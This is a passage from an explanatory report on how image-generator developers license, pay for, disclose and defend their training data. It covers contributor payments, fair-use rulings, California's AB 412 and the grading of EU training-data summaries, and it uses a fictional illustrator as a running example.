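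Getty's announcement is less explicit, since it mentions neither training nor the price. Dataconomy reported that Getty had not disclosed whether OpenAI could train on the images, whereas Getty's October 2025 agreement with the search company Perplexity expressly prohibits training. The deal probably allows OpenAI only to display the images, but the contract is not public, so this reading relies on Getty's description. Artists also cannot learn from the deal what OpenAI trained on before 2026.

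Owners can also sell access for retrieval, where a chatbot looks up material to answer a question, and the IAB notes that they can allow this while forbidding training. Other licences cover evaluation. Diversity Photos, an archive of pictures of people from minority communities, lets AI companies use its library to test for bias. Its founder, Gerald Carter, says a one-year licence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026). In his petition, *Adobe Used Creator Work to Train AI Without Consent*, Carter explains that training on the pictures destroys their value for evaluation, because a model cannot be fairly tested on pictures it has already learned from.

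### How much contributors earn

The simplest payment is a lump sum. Protege's customers have paid flat fees in advance for both pre-training and fine-tuning data. The owner knows what it will receive, but gets nothing extra if the model is very profitable. Owners and developers can also disagree widely on price. Carter says Adobe suggested $5,000 and later $30,000 (about $2.50 a picture) for training on nearly 12,000 of his archive's pictures. He estimates that a permanent licence could easily cost $2 million, or about $167 a picture.

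Shutterstock's contributor fund pays out an average of 20 per cent of what the company receives for datasets, and each contributor's share depends on how much of their material the datasets contain. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports that the photographer Robert Kneschke calculated a median payment of $0.0069 per image. He multiplied this by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's collection to estimate a total of about $4.24 million. The total is a rough guess, because the median is little affected by the largest payments and some of the images may not have been in a dataset.

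Adobe pays contributors a yearly Firefly bonus, which reached its fourth year in September 2026. According to Adobe, the amount depends on how many of a contributor's works it considered for training over 12 months and how many ordinary licences those works sold. In the first year, Adobe weighted the bonus towards sales (Adobe, 2023). A picture that sells well to advertisers can therefore earn more than one that gave the model unusual training material. RedShark News found contributors reporting around $400 for 10,000 photographs in the third year. AIwire (2025) reports that Getty instead promises contributors a continuing percentage of what its generator earns.

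Bria tries to pay owners of training pictures according to how much their work influenced each output. Its software estimates that influence, and owners earn money when it passes a threshold. A rare photograph of a particular bird could earn more than one of thousands of similar sunsets. Protege has also made its first deal to pay by influence. This method seems fairer than paying by the number of pictures if the estimates are accurate, but artists have to trust the software that makes them.

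The table converts the reported amounts to a common scale and adds an invented example.

| Payment | How it is divided | Amount per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock fund, Kneschke's median | By volume of material in datasets | $6.90 |
| Adobe's third bonus, as RedShark News reports it | By images and licence sales | About $40 |
| Adobe's bonus offer to Diversity Photos | By images and licence sales | About $98 |
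| Illustration: $10 million shared among 479 million images | Equally | About $21 |

The real payments cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. In the illustration, the figure of 479 million images comes from the training summary that Getty Images published for its generator, and the $10 million is made up. That gives about 2.1 cents per image, or $21 for a photographer with 1,000 images. If the $10 million were instead the price of the dataset, and the library passed on 20 per cent as Shutterstock does on average, she would receive about $4. Paying $1 per image would cost $479 million.

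Payments are therefore low partly because the datasets are large. A different formula could give some photographers much more, but others would get less unless the developer paid more in total.

### Consent through platform terms

Many contributors object that they never knowingly agreed to training. Adobe's contributor agreement lets the company use pictures for purposes including "developing new features and services", a clause that does not mention AI. Adobe says its existing terms permit it to train Firefly, and it offers contributors no opt-out. Shutterstock relied on a similar right to develop new features and products when it began selling datasets in 2021. The opt-out it added in January 2023 applies only to future datasets.

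Adobe may well be right about the contract. Lebowitz and Lewis note that agreements from before generative AI usually neither permit nor forbid training, so lawyers have to interpret more general wording. They think an agency with a licence to use pictures for any advertising purpose could probably train an advertising model on them, but that a licence for a single commercial would not be enough. Even if a court agreed with Adobe, broad permission to develop "new features" is not the express permission that defines a training licence, and the maker of a picture could have given it without knowing that it covered training.

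Carter and Adobe disagreed about what this wording meant. Carter signed his agreement in 2018 and says he took "new features and services" to mean improvements to the platform that sold his pictures. In June 2023 he asked Adobe to exclude his pictures from training and negotiate a separate licence. Adobe replied in October that the agreement already covered training. Carter turned down a bonus of $1,173.93 and began arbitration, a private alternative to court, in June 2024. The arbitrator rejected all his claims except one for negligence, which Carter dropped because he could not afford to continue. Adobe has asked a court to confirm the arbitrator's decision, and Carter wants it overturned.

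This account is largely Carter's, and Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel. He says the two sides never exchanged documents, so the case may not have covered what Adobe intended when it wrote the clause. He also fears the award will harm other creators. The award would not normally bind a court in another contributor's case, but a similar arbitration clause could keep that contributor out of court.

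Other platforms have used their terms in the same way. Users of the photo-storage site Photobucket are suing it for allegedly using more than 13 billion pictures for AI training. In March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer sent one plaintiff, Niki Hughes, to arbitration under the site's 2024 terms, because the terms she accepted when she joined had warned that the company could impose new ones (Bloomberg Law, *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit*, 2026). He found that the other three had not agreed to arbitrate or did not have to, but paused their claims too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026). In May another judge sent a user's training claims against the design tool Figma to arbitration (Bloomberg Law, *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma*, 2026).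 These rulings concern where users can bring their claims and do not decide whether the companies had permission to train.

Contributors also complain that they cannot check their pay. Shutterstock calculates payments from an internal database of every item in every dataset it has created, but contributors' earnings summaries show only a single entry for the fund. A photographer can see that she earned $6.90 but not which pictures earned it. Since the database already exists, showing each contributor her own entries would probably be much easier than building a training log from scratch.

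The platforms reply that contributors are better off than artists whose work other companies scrape without paying. Adobe says it pays the bonus even though its terms already allow training. Shutterstock says that by November 2023 its fund had paid hundreds of thousands of artists and only about 1 per cent of contributors had opted out. The low opt-out rate may mean that most were content, but Shutterstock included contributors by default, so many may never have found the setting.

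Adobe has also begun asking some contributors for particular kinds of pictures through paid assignments called Missions. If Adobe tells a photographer that the pictures are for training, she can decide whether to accept before she makes them. But Adobe chooses whom to invite, and the assignments give contributors no say over pictures it has already used.

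## The case against mandatory records and licences

Opposition to compulsory records and licences extends well beyond AI companies. AB 412, a Californian bill, would have let copyright owners ask developers about works the owners held. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists Creative Commons, Public Knowledge and Library Futures among the bill's opponents, alongside technology trade associations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group, told legislators that it supports "thoughtful transparency" but considered this bill unworkable.

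Opponents argue that developers don't need permission to train, that nobody can compile a list of the copyrighted works in a large dataset, that the costs would favour the biggest companies, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

### Whether developers need permission

US law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works, but fair use is not infringement. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A developer that trained on Nina Harrow's harbour drawing would say it wanted to teach a model statistical patterns and never showed the drawing to anyone. Harrow would answer that the developer uses the finished generator to sell harbour pictures to her clients.

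Supporters of text and data mining exceptions similarly argue that analysing a work by computer does not replace looking at it. The EU has written such exceptions into law but lets owners opt out by reserving their rights, an option that fair use does not give them.

In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff knew of only three US trial court rulings that directly address whether AI training is fair use, all of them about text.

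In Bartz v. Anthropic, book authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on their books was "quintessentially transformative" and a fair use. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer, but mainly because the 13 authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market. He thought that authors with better evidence would often win, because a model can produce an endless stream of competing books without copying any of theirs. This theory, known as market dilution, may suit stock photography even better than novels, since a buyer who needs a picture of a harbour at dusk often doesn't care who took it.

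The third case had the opposite outcome. The start-up Ross Intelligence asked to license material from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training memos that contractors had written using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. A judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in 2025, and the Third Circuit appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

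The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view of the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes further than Madigan and reports that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If that is right, the licensing deals that picture libraries have already made would do much to defeat the fair use defence for image generators.

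The court described its decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* narrowly, as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that hoped to compete directly with Westlaw by using its headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross's tool found relevant passages in existing court opinions and generated nothing itself, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a program that makes new pictures.

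#### The Copyright Office and the administration

The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025 (Jenner & Block, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*). The Office thought that whether training is fair use depended on the facts, including where the developer got the works, what the model was for, what it produced and whether licences were available. It thought noncommercial research that doesn't reproduce the works could well be fair use. It considered copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content unlikely to be fair use, especially where the developer could reasonably have bought a licence.

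Soon afterwards, the Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Supreme Court on 30 June 2026 left in place an order keeping her in post while she contests her removal. The Office could therefore still publish a final report, which courts could find persuasive but would not have to follow.

The US administration sides with the developers. According to Out-Law News, it said in its March 2026 policy framework that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. It added that courts should settle the question and Congress should not interfere. On 1 September it put that view to the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI. The filing appears to be the government's first in this wave of lawsuits and has only advisory weight, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New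 York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) asks the court to judge training separately from what the model later produces. It argues that training alone shows nothing to the public and so cannot replace the original. The Department also rejects the market dilution argument, because nobody can own a genre. It points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and she did not owe him damages for every book she later published.

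The filing addresses language models trained on text, but one benefit of AI it lists is that a writer with little money can generate an image for an article, "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". Photographers complain of losing exactly this work and these licence fees. Both sides largely agree that the loss happens, but they disagree about whether copyright law should count it as a harm.

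US courts had not settled the issue as of 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, considers the OpenAI litigation the most important opportunity to resolve it. For image generators, the February 2027 hearing in the visual artists' case may matter more.

#### What fair use would mean for records

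If training is fair use, current US law gives little basis for making developers buy licences. This argument is weaker against mandatory records. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the rulings depended on how the developer acquired the works and how the model affected their market, so there is no blanket answer on whether training is fair use. An artist who wants to sue over a similar-looking output must also show that the developer copied her work or had access to it. If her work is little known, she may be able to find out only through an expensive lawsuit.

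BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that a state should not penalise developers for failing to answer questions about conduct that federal judges have found lawful. Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case weakens this objection because it did not find all such conduct lawful.

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. It had no licence to train on either group.

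Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic destroyed each printed book, which left no extra copy. But he did not excuse the pirated library, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer used the copies for training and discarded them at once. Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies, agreeing to a $1.5 billion fund for nearly 500,000 works, or about $3,000 each. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills.

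The $3,000 was the price of settling a piracy claim, and is little guide to what a training licence for a book should cost, let alone one for a photograph. Mills describes it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which is misleading because the scanned books were unlicensed too, and Anthropic paid only their purchase price to train on them.

The case makes acquisition records more valuable. A company that can show where, when and on what terms it acquired each file can separate its lawful copies from the others. Lowenstein Sandler advises preserving evidence of data sources and licensing history because it expects these facts to influence the next cases more than general arguments about AI.

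It is less clear which pictures count as pirated. Most scraped images came from public web pages, not pirate libraries, but those pages include unauthorised reposts and watermarked previews from picture libraries. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat these like pirated books. Judges also differ on how much piracy matters. Meta had also taken its books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria still found its training fair.

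The settlement also gives developers a reason not to keep records, since a precise log of pirated files would help anyone suing them. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), from the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, quotes journalists who investigated training data in 2023 and concluded that many companies avoid documenting theirs, even internally, for fear of finding copyrighted or personal material. If logs are voluntary, companies with little to hide will probably keep better ones than the rest.

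### Whether anyone can compile the list

AB 412 changed considerably between 2025 and 2026, so some criticisms apply only to earlier drafts. The first version required developers to document every registered copyrighted work in their training data, according to the California Assembly. The draft of 28 May 2026 still required them to record the works they knew about and make reasonable efforts to identify the rest, along with their owners.

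EFF called it practically impossible to check the copyright status of every work in a training set. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and some owners can register without depositing a copy that the public can see. Pictures on the open web may be registered, available under a free Creative Commons licence, or out of copyright, often with nothing to tell them apart. A developer with a billion scraped pictures would have to research each one.

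This seems right about the May draft. In June, however, legislators removed the duty to compile a list in advance. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), as amended on 30 June, owners would have started the process:

1. The owner proves her identity and gives the registration number of her work, plus anything else the developer reasonably needs.
2. The developer has 30 days to search its training datasets and related records for exact or substantially similar copies. The search must be able to recognise a picture after cropping, resizing or a change of file format.
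3. The developer sends her a list of any of her works that it finds.

Harrow would therefore have told the developer which drawing to look for, and the developer would not have had to identify anyone else's.

After the first June amendments, BSA still argued that compliance was impossible. It said that registration numbers almost never appear in training data, and that developers train on processed data, not on the original works. The first point is correct, and a number alone would not help a developer find a drawing. But the bill let developers ask for more information. Although they could not demand a copy good enough to train on, they could presumably have asked for a perceptual fingerprint, which still matches after an image is resized.

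Transparency Coalition.ai, which supported the bill, answered that companies have used fingerprints to match pictures, text and sound for about 30 years, and that a record of the data is a by-product of basic data engineering. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle for images. A common type of perceptual fingerprint takes up 8 bytes, so fingerprints for a billion pictures need about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But the developer has to calculate them while it still has the files, so a company that deleted its pictures after training might have nothing to search.

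A match also wouldn't prove that the developer had trained on the drawing. The bill's opponents pointed out that developers clean their data and set some of it aside for testing, so a picture can be in the collection without being used for training. This weakness mainly limits how confidently a developer could answer. The developer could still report that it had the drawing but that its records did not show whether the drawing was used for training.

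#### The limits of the bill

Even the final version would have left many artists without an answer. It covered pictures only if they were in the Copyright Office's records, so Harrow would have had to register her drawing first. It required a list of matching works but not the source of each copy, and the source was the decisive fact in the Anthropic case.

The bill also exempted models trained only on free public datasets, on the developer's own works, or on works licensed "for the disclosed purpose of training a GenAI model". Adobe's licences might not have met that last condition, because its contributor agreement mentions "new features and services" but not AI.

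Critics also objected to the penalties. Owners could claim $1,000 for each violation, and each day of delay counted as a new violation. If 100 owners each waited 30 extra days, the developer could have owed $3 million. The amendments of 30 June softened this by requiring owners to give 30 days' notice before suing and treating the violation as cured if the developer responded within that time.

The bill's opponents also argued that federal copyright law preempts a state law like this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the Copyright Act did not expressly preempt the bill, because the bill neither prevented training nor required payment. The committee was less sure whether a court would see the bill as an obstacle to the Act's purposes.

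The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. On 3 August it went onto the suspense file, where the Senate's Appropriations Committee keeps bills while it decides which can proceed. The committee held it there on 13 August, which ended its chances for the two-year session. No developer ever had to comply with the bill, so the dispute over whether compliance is feasible remains unresolved.

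### Who could afford to comply

EFF argues on economic grounds that compulsory licensing would help the companies it is supposed to restrain, because only a few companies own large libraries or can afford to license enough material (*California’s A.B. 412*, republished by Techdirt, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice agrees that licence fees could leave training to the largest technology companies, and adds that much of the money would go to old media companies with big archives.

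Whether this is right depends heavily on the price per picture. The table uses the contributor payments and the offers described in the previous section, plus one invented price for comparison. It shows the cost at each price of a billion images and of 479 million, the number Getty reports for its own generator.

| Price per image | Basis | 1 billion images | 479 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
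| $0.0069 | Kneschke's median payment to Shutterstock contributors | $6.9 million | $3.3 million |
| $0.0345 | Estimated buyer's price, if that payment was 20 per cent of it | $34.5 million | $16.5 million |
| $1 | Illustration | $1 billion | $479 million |
| $2.50 | Adobe's later offer to Diversity Photos | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $167 | Carter's estimate for a permanent licence | $167 billion | $80 billion |

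The second row is probably the closest to a bulk price, but it is a rough guess. Shutterstock may have sold the same picture to several buyers, in which case each paid less. Diversity Photos is a small specialist archive, so its prices would not apply to a billion ordinary snapshots.

At 3.45 cents per picture, a billion images would cost $34.5 million. That is roughly half the estimate of $63 million that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites for the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A large company could easily pay $34.5 million, but a start-up with $5 million in funding could not. At $2.50 per picture, the bill would be $2.5 billion, about 40 times the GPT-4 figure, and would deter almost everyone.

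Supporters of licensing can point to image generators already trained on licensed pictures. Getty's and Adobe's are the best known, but both companies had an archive before they built a generator, so they are consistent with EFF's argument. Bria is a better counterexample because it pays data partners according to how much their data influences the generated images, which spreads the cost over time. A new company that did the same might not need to raise the full price of its licences before it had customers.

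Developers can also use out-of-copyright or openly licensed pictures for free, but they would have to trust the labels. EFF's complaint about unreliable copyright information on the web applies here too, since anyone can upload someone else's photograph and mark it as free to use.

Records should cost small developers much less than licences would. EFF warned in 2025 that AB 412 would burden even two-person start-ups, and the bill never exempted companies for being small. But the final version limited the search to records that the developer itself maintained. Two designers who fine-tuned someone else's model on 5,000 pictures would have had to check only those pictures, not the billions used to train the original. To learn about the original model, a copyright owner would have had to ask its maker.

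### Trade secrets

Choosing, filtering and combining training data takes skill, and two companies that start with the same web pages can build very different models. BSA argues that California's trade secrets law may protect a compilation of training data even when each item in it is public, because competitors would gain from knowing how the developer put it together. OpenAI cited both competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models" when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data.

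This is an argument against publishing a training log, but hardly against keeping one, since an internal log reveals nothing until someone else reads it. The EU allowed for this difference by requiring only a general public summary. Telling one owner at a time whether their work was used reveals more than a private log but less than a published one. If a developer tells Harrow that it trained on her harbour drawing, a rival learns almost nothing about the other billion pictures.

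The risk grows with the size of the owner. AB 412 let an owner ask about many works in a single request, once every three months. Getty could have asked about millions of photographs and worked out from the answers which kinds of picture a developer preferred. Getty also sells its own image generator, so it would have been learning about a competitor. A court can let only lawyers and independent experts see such details, but AB 412 had no comparable rule on what owners could do with the answers.

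## What published summaries tell an artist

Nina Harrow, the fictional illustrator, keeps her drawings on her own portfolio site and wants to know whether an AI developer copied them from there, which crawler it used, and how she can object. She can now look for answers in documents that developers publish.

Midjourney used to disclose almost nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford comparison of AI companies, gave it 14 out of 100, against an average of 40. Only xAI scored as low. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* scores the company zero on explaining how it acquires data, because it had provided no information. Midjourney has since published a statement under California's law, dated 20 January 2026, and an EU summary dated 17 March. The two laws have produced information that the company had not volunteered, but it may not be the information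 Harrow needs.

### Whether a developer copied from her site

The EU form has a field for the names of the main websites a company crawled, written like "example.com". In that field, Midjourney (2026) lists ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". If Harrow's address ends in .com, she learns only that Midjourney crawled some .com sites. A list of actual site names might also have left out her small site, but it would probably have included any large hosting platform where she had posted her work.

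Midjourney also states that it used public datasets but doesn't name any, so Harrow can't search them the way artists could search LAION-5B. Under other sources, the company lists datasets "acquired through its business operations", which could describe almost any dataset.

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for Firefly Image Model 5, is more helpful. Adobe says it used no crawlers. Between March 2023 and May 2024 it searched selected photo-hosting, museum and educational sites for pictures that were in the public domain or whose owners had released them from copyright. It names one of the sites, Flickr.com, and links to a public dataset, OpenImages v7, which Harrow could check. If the summary is accurate, Adobe did not take drawings from her portfolio site.

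Adobe could still have received them from someone else. It ticked "yes" to obtaining private datasets from third parties, such as data brokers, outside its licensing agreements with rightsholders. The form asks for a general description of these datasets, but Adobe left it out. The supplier may have had permission for every picture, but Harrow cannot tell who the supplier was or whether it had visited her site.

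The summary doesn't mention Adobe Stock either. Adobe answered "no" when asked whether it trained on user data from its other products, which may surprise photographers who uploaded pictures to its stock library. The answer is consistent with the form, because the European Commission's user-data section doesn't cover material that users license to a company. Their pictures would count as licensed data, for which Adobe only has to tick a box.

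Microsoft's summary for its image generator MAI-Image-2 seems to have the same gap as Midjourney's. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries by answering a long list of questions about each one. In the lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), Microsoft scores zero for the accessibility of its information on crawled data. That score depends only on whether the list of domains is easy to access, so Harrow probably cannot search Microsoft's summary for her site or for a platform that hosts her work.

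OpenAI's California disclosure is similarly general. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Copyright owners cannot tell from it whether their works are included.

### Which crawler visited

Midjourney wrote "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations" in the form's field for the crawler's name. This may mean that another company crawls the web on its behalf, since Midjourney would not need a deal to use its own software. The field covers crawlers run by the company itself or by others on its behalf.

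With the crawler's name, Harrow could search her site's records for past visits, because web servers commonly record the name that each visiting program gives. A match would be good evidence that the crawler had come, but it would not prove that Midjourney trained on what the crawler collected. She could also block the crawler by name in her site's robots.txt file.

Without the name of Midjourney's crawler, she could tell every crawler to stay away, but that would also turn away the search engines that help clients find her. She could instead block the AI crawlers she has heard of and hope that Midjourney's is among them.

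Microsoft probably does better on this question. It scored 100 for the clarity of its crawling information, and three of the questions behind that score are about whether it properly identifies its crawlers. If it does, Harrow could block them without knowing whether they have already visited her site.

### How she can object

Midjourney is inconsistent about how it treats robots.txt. In one field it describes its crawlers as "designed to respect robots.txt rules". In another, about how it respected opt-outs, it says it honoured these files "where appropriate", without explaining when honouring them would be inappropriate. Harrow should still add a block, but she cannot be sure it will work.

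A block may also come too late, because Midjourney reports crawling from 2023 onwards and may already have her drawings. Its summary describes no way to have them removed. A block on her site would not cover copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

Midjourney (2026) is more direct about permission in its California statement. It says its training data includes licensed data, public domain data and "data that may be protected by copyright and is used under fair use". If Harrow asked whether the company had permission for her drawing, it could answer that it didn't need any under US law, without saying whether it had used the drawing.

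Adobe, by contrast, wrote in the field on opt-outs that the question did not apply because it did not rely on the EU's text and data mining exception for this model. This implies that it had some other legal basis for every picture, including those in the datasets it left undescribed. If Harrow found that Adobe had her drawing, she could reasonably ask which licence covered it. The lab gave Microsoft only 16.67 out of 100 for completeness in the part of the form that covers opt-outs and illegal content.

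Midjourney and Adobe each give an email address for their EU representative. Harrow could write to ask whether they used content from her domain, but they do not have to answer.

### Checking a summary with arithmetic

Harrow cannot inspect Midjourney's data, but she can check whether its figures are consistent. The company reports more than 1 billion images and less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, which is less than one token per image. Yet Midjourney says the text includes image captions, and a caption such as "harbour at dusk, by Nina Harrow" would use at least six tokens.

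Bria, which trains its generators on licensed pictures, reports 19.2 billion tokens for 479 million images, or about 40 tokens per image. If Midjourney's captions were as long, 1 billion tokens would cover only 25 million pictures, or at most 2.5 per cent of its collection. Even at 10 tokens per caption, Midjourney could have captioned fewer than 100 million pictures.

The most likely innocent explanation is that Midjourney counted most captions as image data and reported only separate collections of text as text. It lists "textual metadata associated with images" under images, which supports this. Adobe may have done the same, since it gives no figure for text even though Firefly makes pictures from written prompts. Midjourney could also have counted identical captions only once, or used many pictures without captions, for example to train the autoencoder, which doesn't need text.

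Midjourney could have explained its counting rule in the form's optional comments field, but it wrote "N/A". The arithmetic therefore gives Harrow good reason to ask how Midjourney counted, but it does not show that either figure is false.

Midjourney states in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in 2022, but its EU summary gives the crawling period as 2023 to the present. These dates can both be correct, because the EU summary covers a recent family of models and the California statement covers earlier ones too. Midjourney may also have started with datasets that others had compiled and crawled the web itself only later. The difference would matter to Harrow if she had taken her site down at the end of 2022.

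This kind of arithmetic works only when the figures are precise enough to conflict. Midjourney and Adobe both chose the top band, "more than 1 billion images", so one could have used many times as many as the other. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found the same problem with text, where a small open model and some of the largest commercial ones fell into the same top band. Maynard also points out that the form covers which types of source a company used, but not how much of each. Adobe's undescribed datasets could therefore account for anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred million of Firefly's pictures.

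### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The lab's grades are the most systematic comparison of these documents. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain how they work. The researchers divided the EU form into single pieces of information and wrote 242 questions, which they call metrics. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions:

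- Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a grade for transparency, meaning how well the company provides the required information.
- Accessibility and comprehension count towards a grade for usefulness, meaning how easily people can find, understand and act on it.

A grader gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies it by a weight from 1 to 25. Giving the date of the last update is worth 1 point. The list of crawled domains is worth up to 100 points, from four 25-point questions on whether it exists, is accurate, is easy to access and is readable. The lab converts the total into a percentage of the maximum score and assigns a grade. An A+ requires 95 per cent, a B+ 80, a C+ 60 and a D+ 40, and anything below 25 is an F.

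These were the grades for image and video models at the start of December 2026, from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Model | Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO and Bria 3.2 | Bria | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| MAI-Image-2 and 2.5 | Microsoft | C+ | D+ |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
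| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Midjourney image and video family | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Midjourney has the lowest transparency grade in the table, which fits Harrow's experience. But its grade for usefulness to someone who wants to act on the information is the same as OpenAI's and Meta's.

Bria's high grades partly reflect how little the form requires companies to report about licensed data. The lab skips questions that do not apply, so a company that crawls nothing loses no points for leaving the crawling fields empty. Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria 3.2's summary describes only licensed data, which "requires relatively little disclosure". It scored 100 per cent for transparency about private data, which a company can do without naming any licensors.

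The grades also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they chose the weights by discussing how important each piece of information seemed. In the first round, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence than two people reaching the same scores independently. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet tested the framework with copyright owners or other people who would use the summaries. The usefulness grade is therefore their estimate of what would help someone like Harrow.

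### What the correctness score means

AI Accountability Lab defines correctness as whether information is "accurate, validated, and reliable", but its graders cannot see the training data. The lab's *Methodology* explains that they assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. They can lower the score if an error is found later.

Firefly shows the effect of this rule. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gives Adobe's summary 98.77 out of 100 for correctness, with points lost only on questions about the document itself. The section on private datasets scores 100 for correctness but 9.09 for completeness. Under the published weights, 8 of the 88 completeness points that seem to apply are for ticking boxes and 80 are for describing the third-party datasets. Adobe ticked the boxes but described none of the datasets, so it got 8 out of 88, or 9.09 per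 cent.

Adobe therefore got full marks for correctness in the section where it disclosed least. The 98.77 means that the graders found almost nothing in the document that contradicted itself, so a company that invented a consistent set of answers could get the same score. A customer might misread it as the lab's confirmation of almost everything Adobe says about Firefly's data.

A low score is equally weak evidence that a company lied. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 and Meta's generator, the ​latter assessed in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Image* (2026), both score 73.12 for correctness on crawled data. The correctness questions in that section carry 93 points, including 25 for the accuracy of the domain list. A company that lost only those 25 would score 68 out of 93, or 73.12 per cent. Both companies also scored zero for the accessibility of their lists, so they probably lost the points because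 they gave no usable list, not because the lab found a false statement.

The grades are still useful for comparing how well companies filled in the form. But Harrow could not conclude from an A that a company had listed all its sources, or from Midjourney's D that anything it wrote is untrue. To find out, someone would have to compare the summaries with the companies' own records, and Maynard notes that nobody outside the companies audits the answers.

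### The lab's complaints and the replies

On 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab published its main complaints in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The summaries it assessed averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

The first problem was finding the summaries. The researchers came across some only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation. An illustrator with less time and no list of models to check might reasonably conclude that there was no summary.

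The lab also found that no company had named the websites it crawled. Adobe's mention of Flickr is only a partial exception, since Adobe says it did not crawl the site. Some companies left out the names of their crawlers, which the lab considers a clear omission because it prevents site owners from blocking them. Most companies that used the web archive Common Crawl did not say which version they used. Each version contains pages collected at a particular time, so knowing the version would have let Harrow check whether her site was included.

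Another complaint is that vague wording leaves it unclear what a company did. In its summary, for example, Midjourney ticked "yes" to training on synthetic data, then added that it "may use internal models" to generate that data. It also entered "N/A" where the form asks about those internal models, so Harrow cannot find out whether they were trained on scraped art.

The lab concludes that most companies are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The missing names are strong evidence that the companies did not complete the form properly, but weaker evidence of their motives. Orr's explanation is that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to remain vague. Midjourney is fighting Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. in court, and a precise list of websites could help the studios. Before the Commission began enforcing the rules, the companies may also have been unsure how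 much detail it would require.

Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough. He argues that people cannot challenge a company's choice of data unless they also know the reasons for it. That seems right for a researcher who wants to know why a dataset contains so few pictures from some countries. Harrow's problem is simpler, and a crawler's name and a real list of domains would help her even without an explanation.

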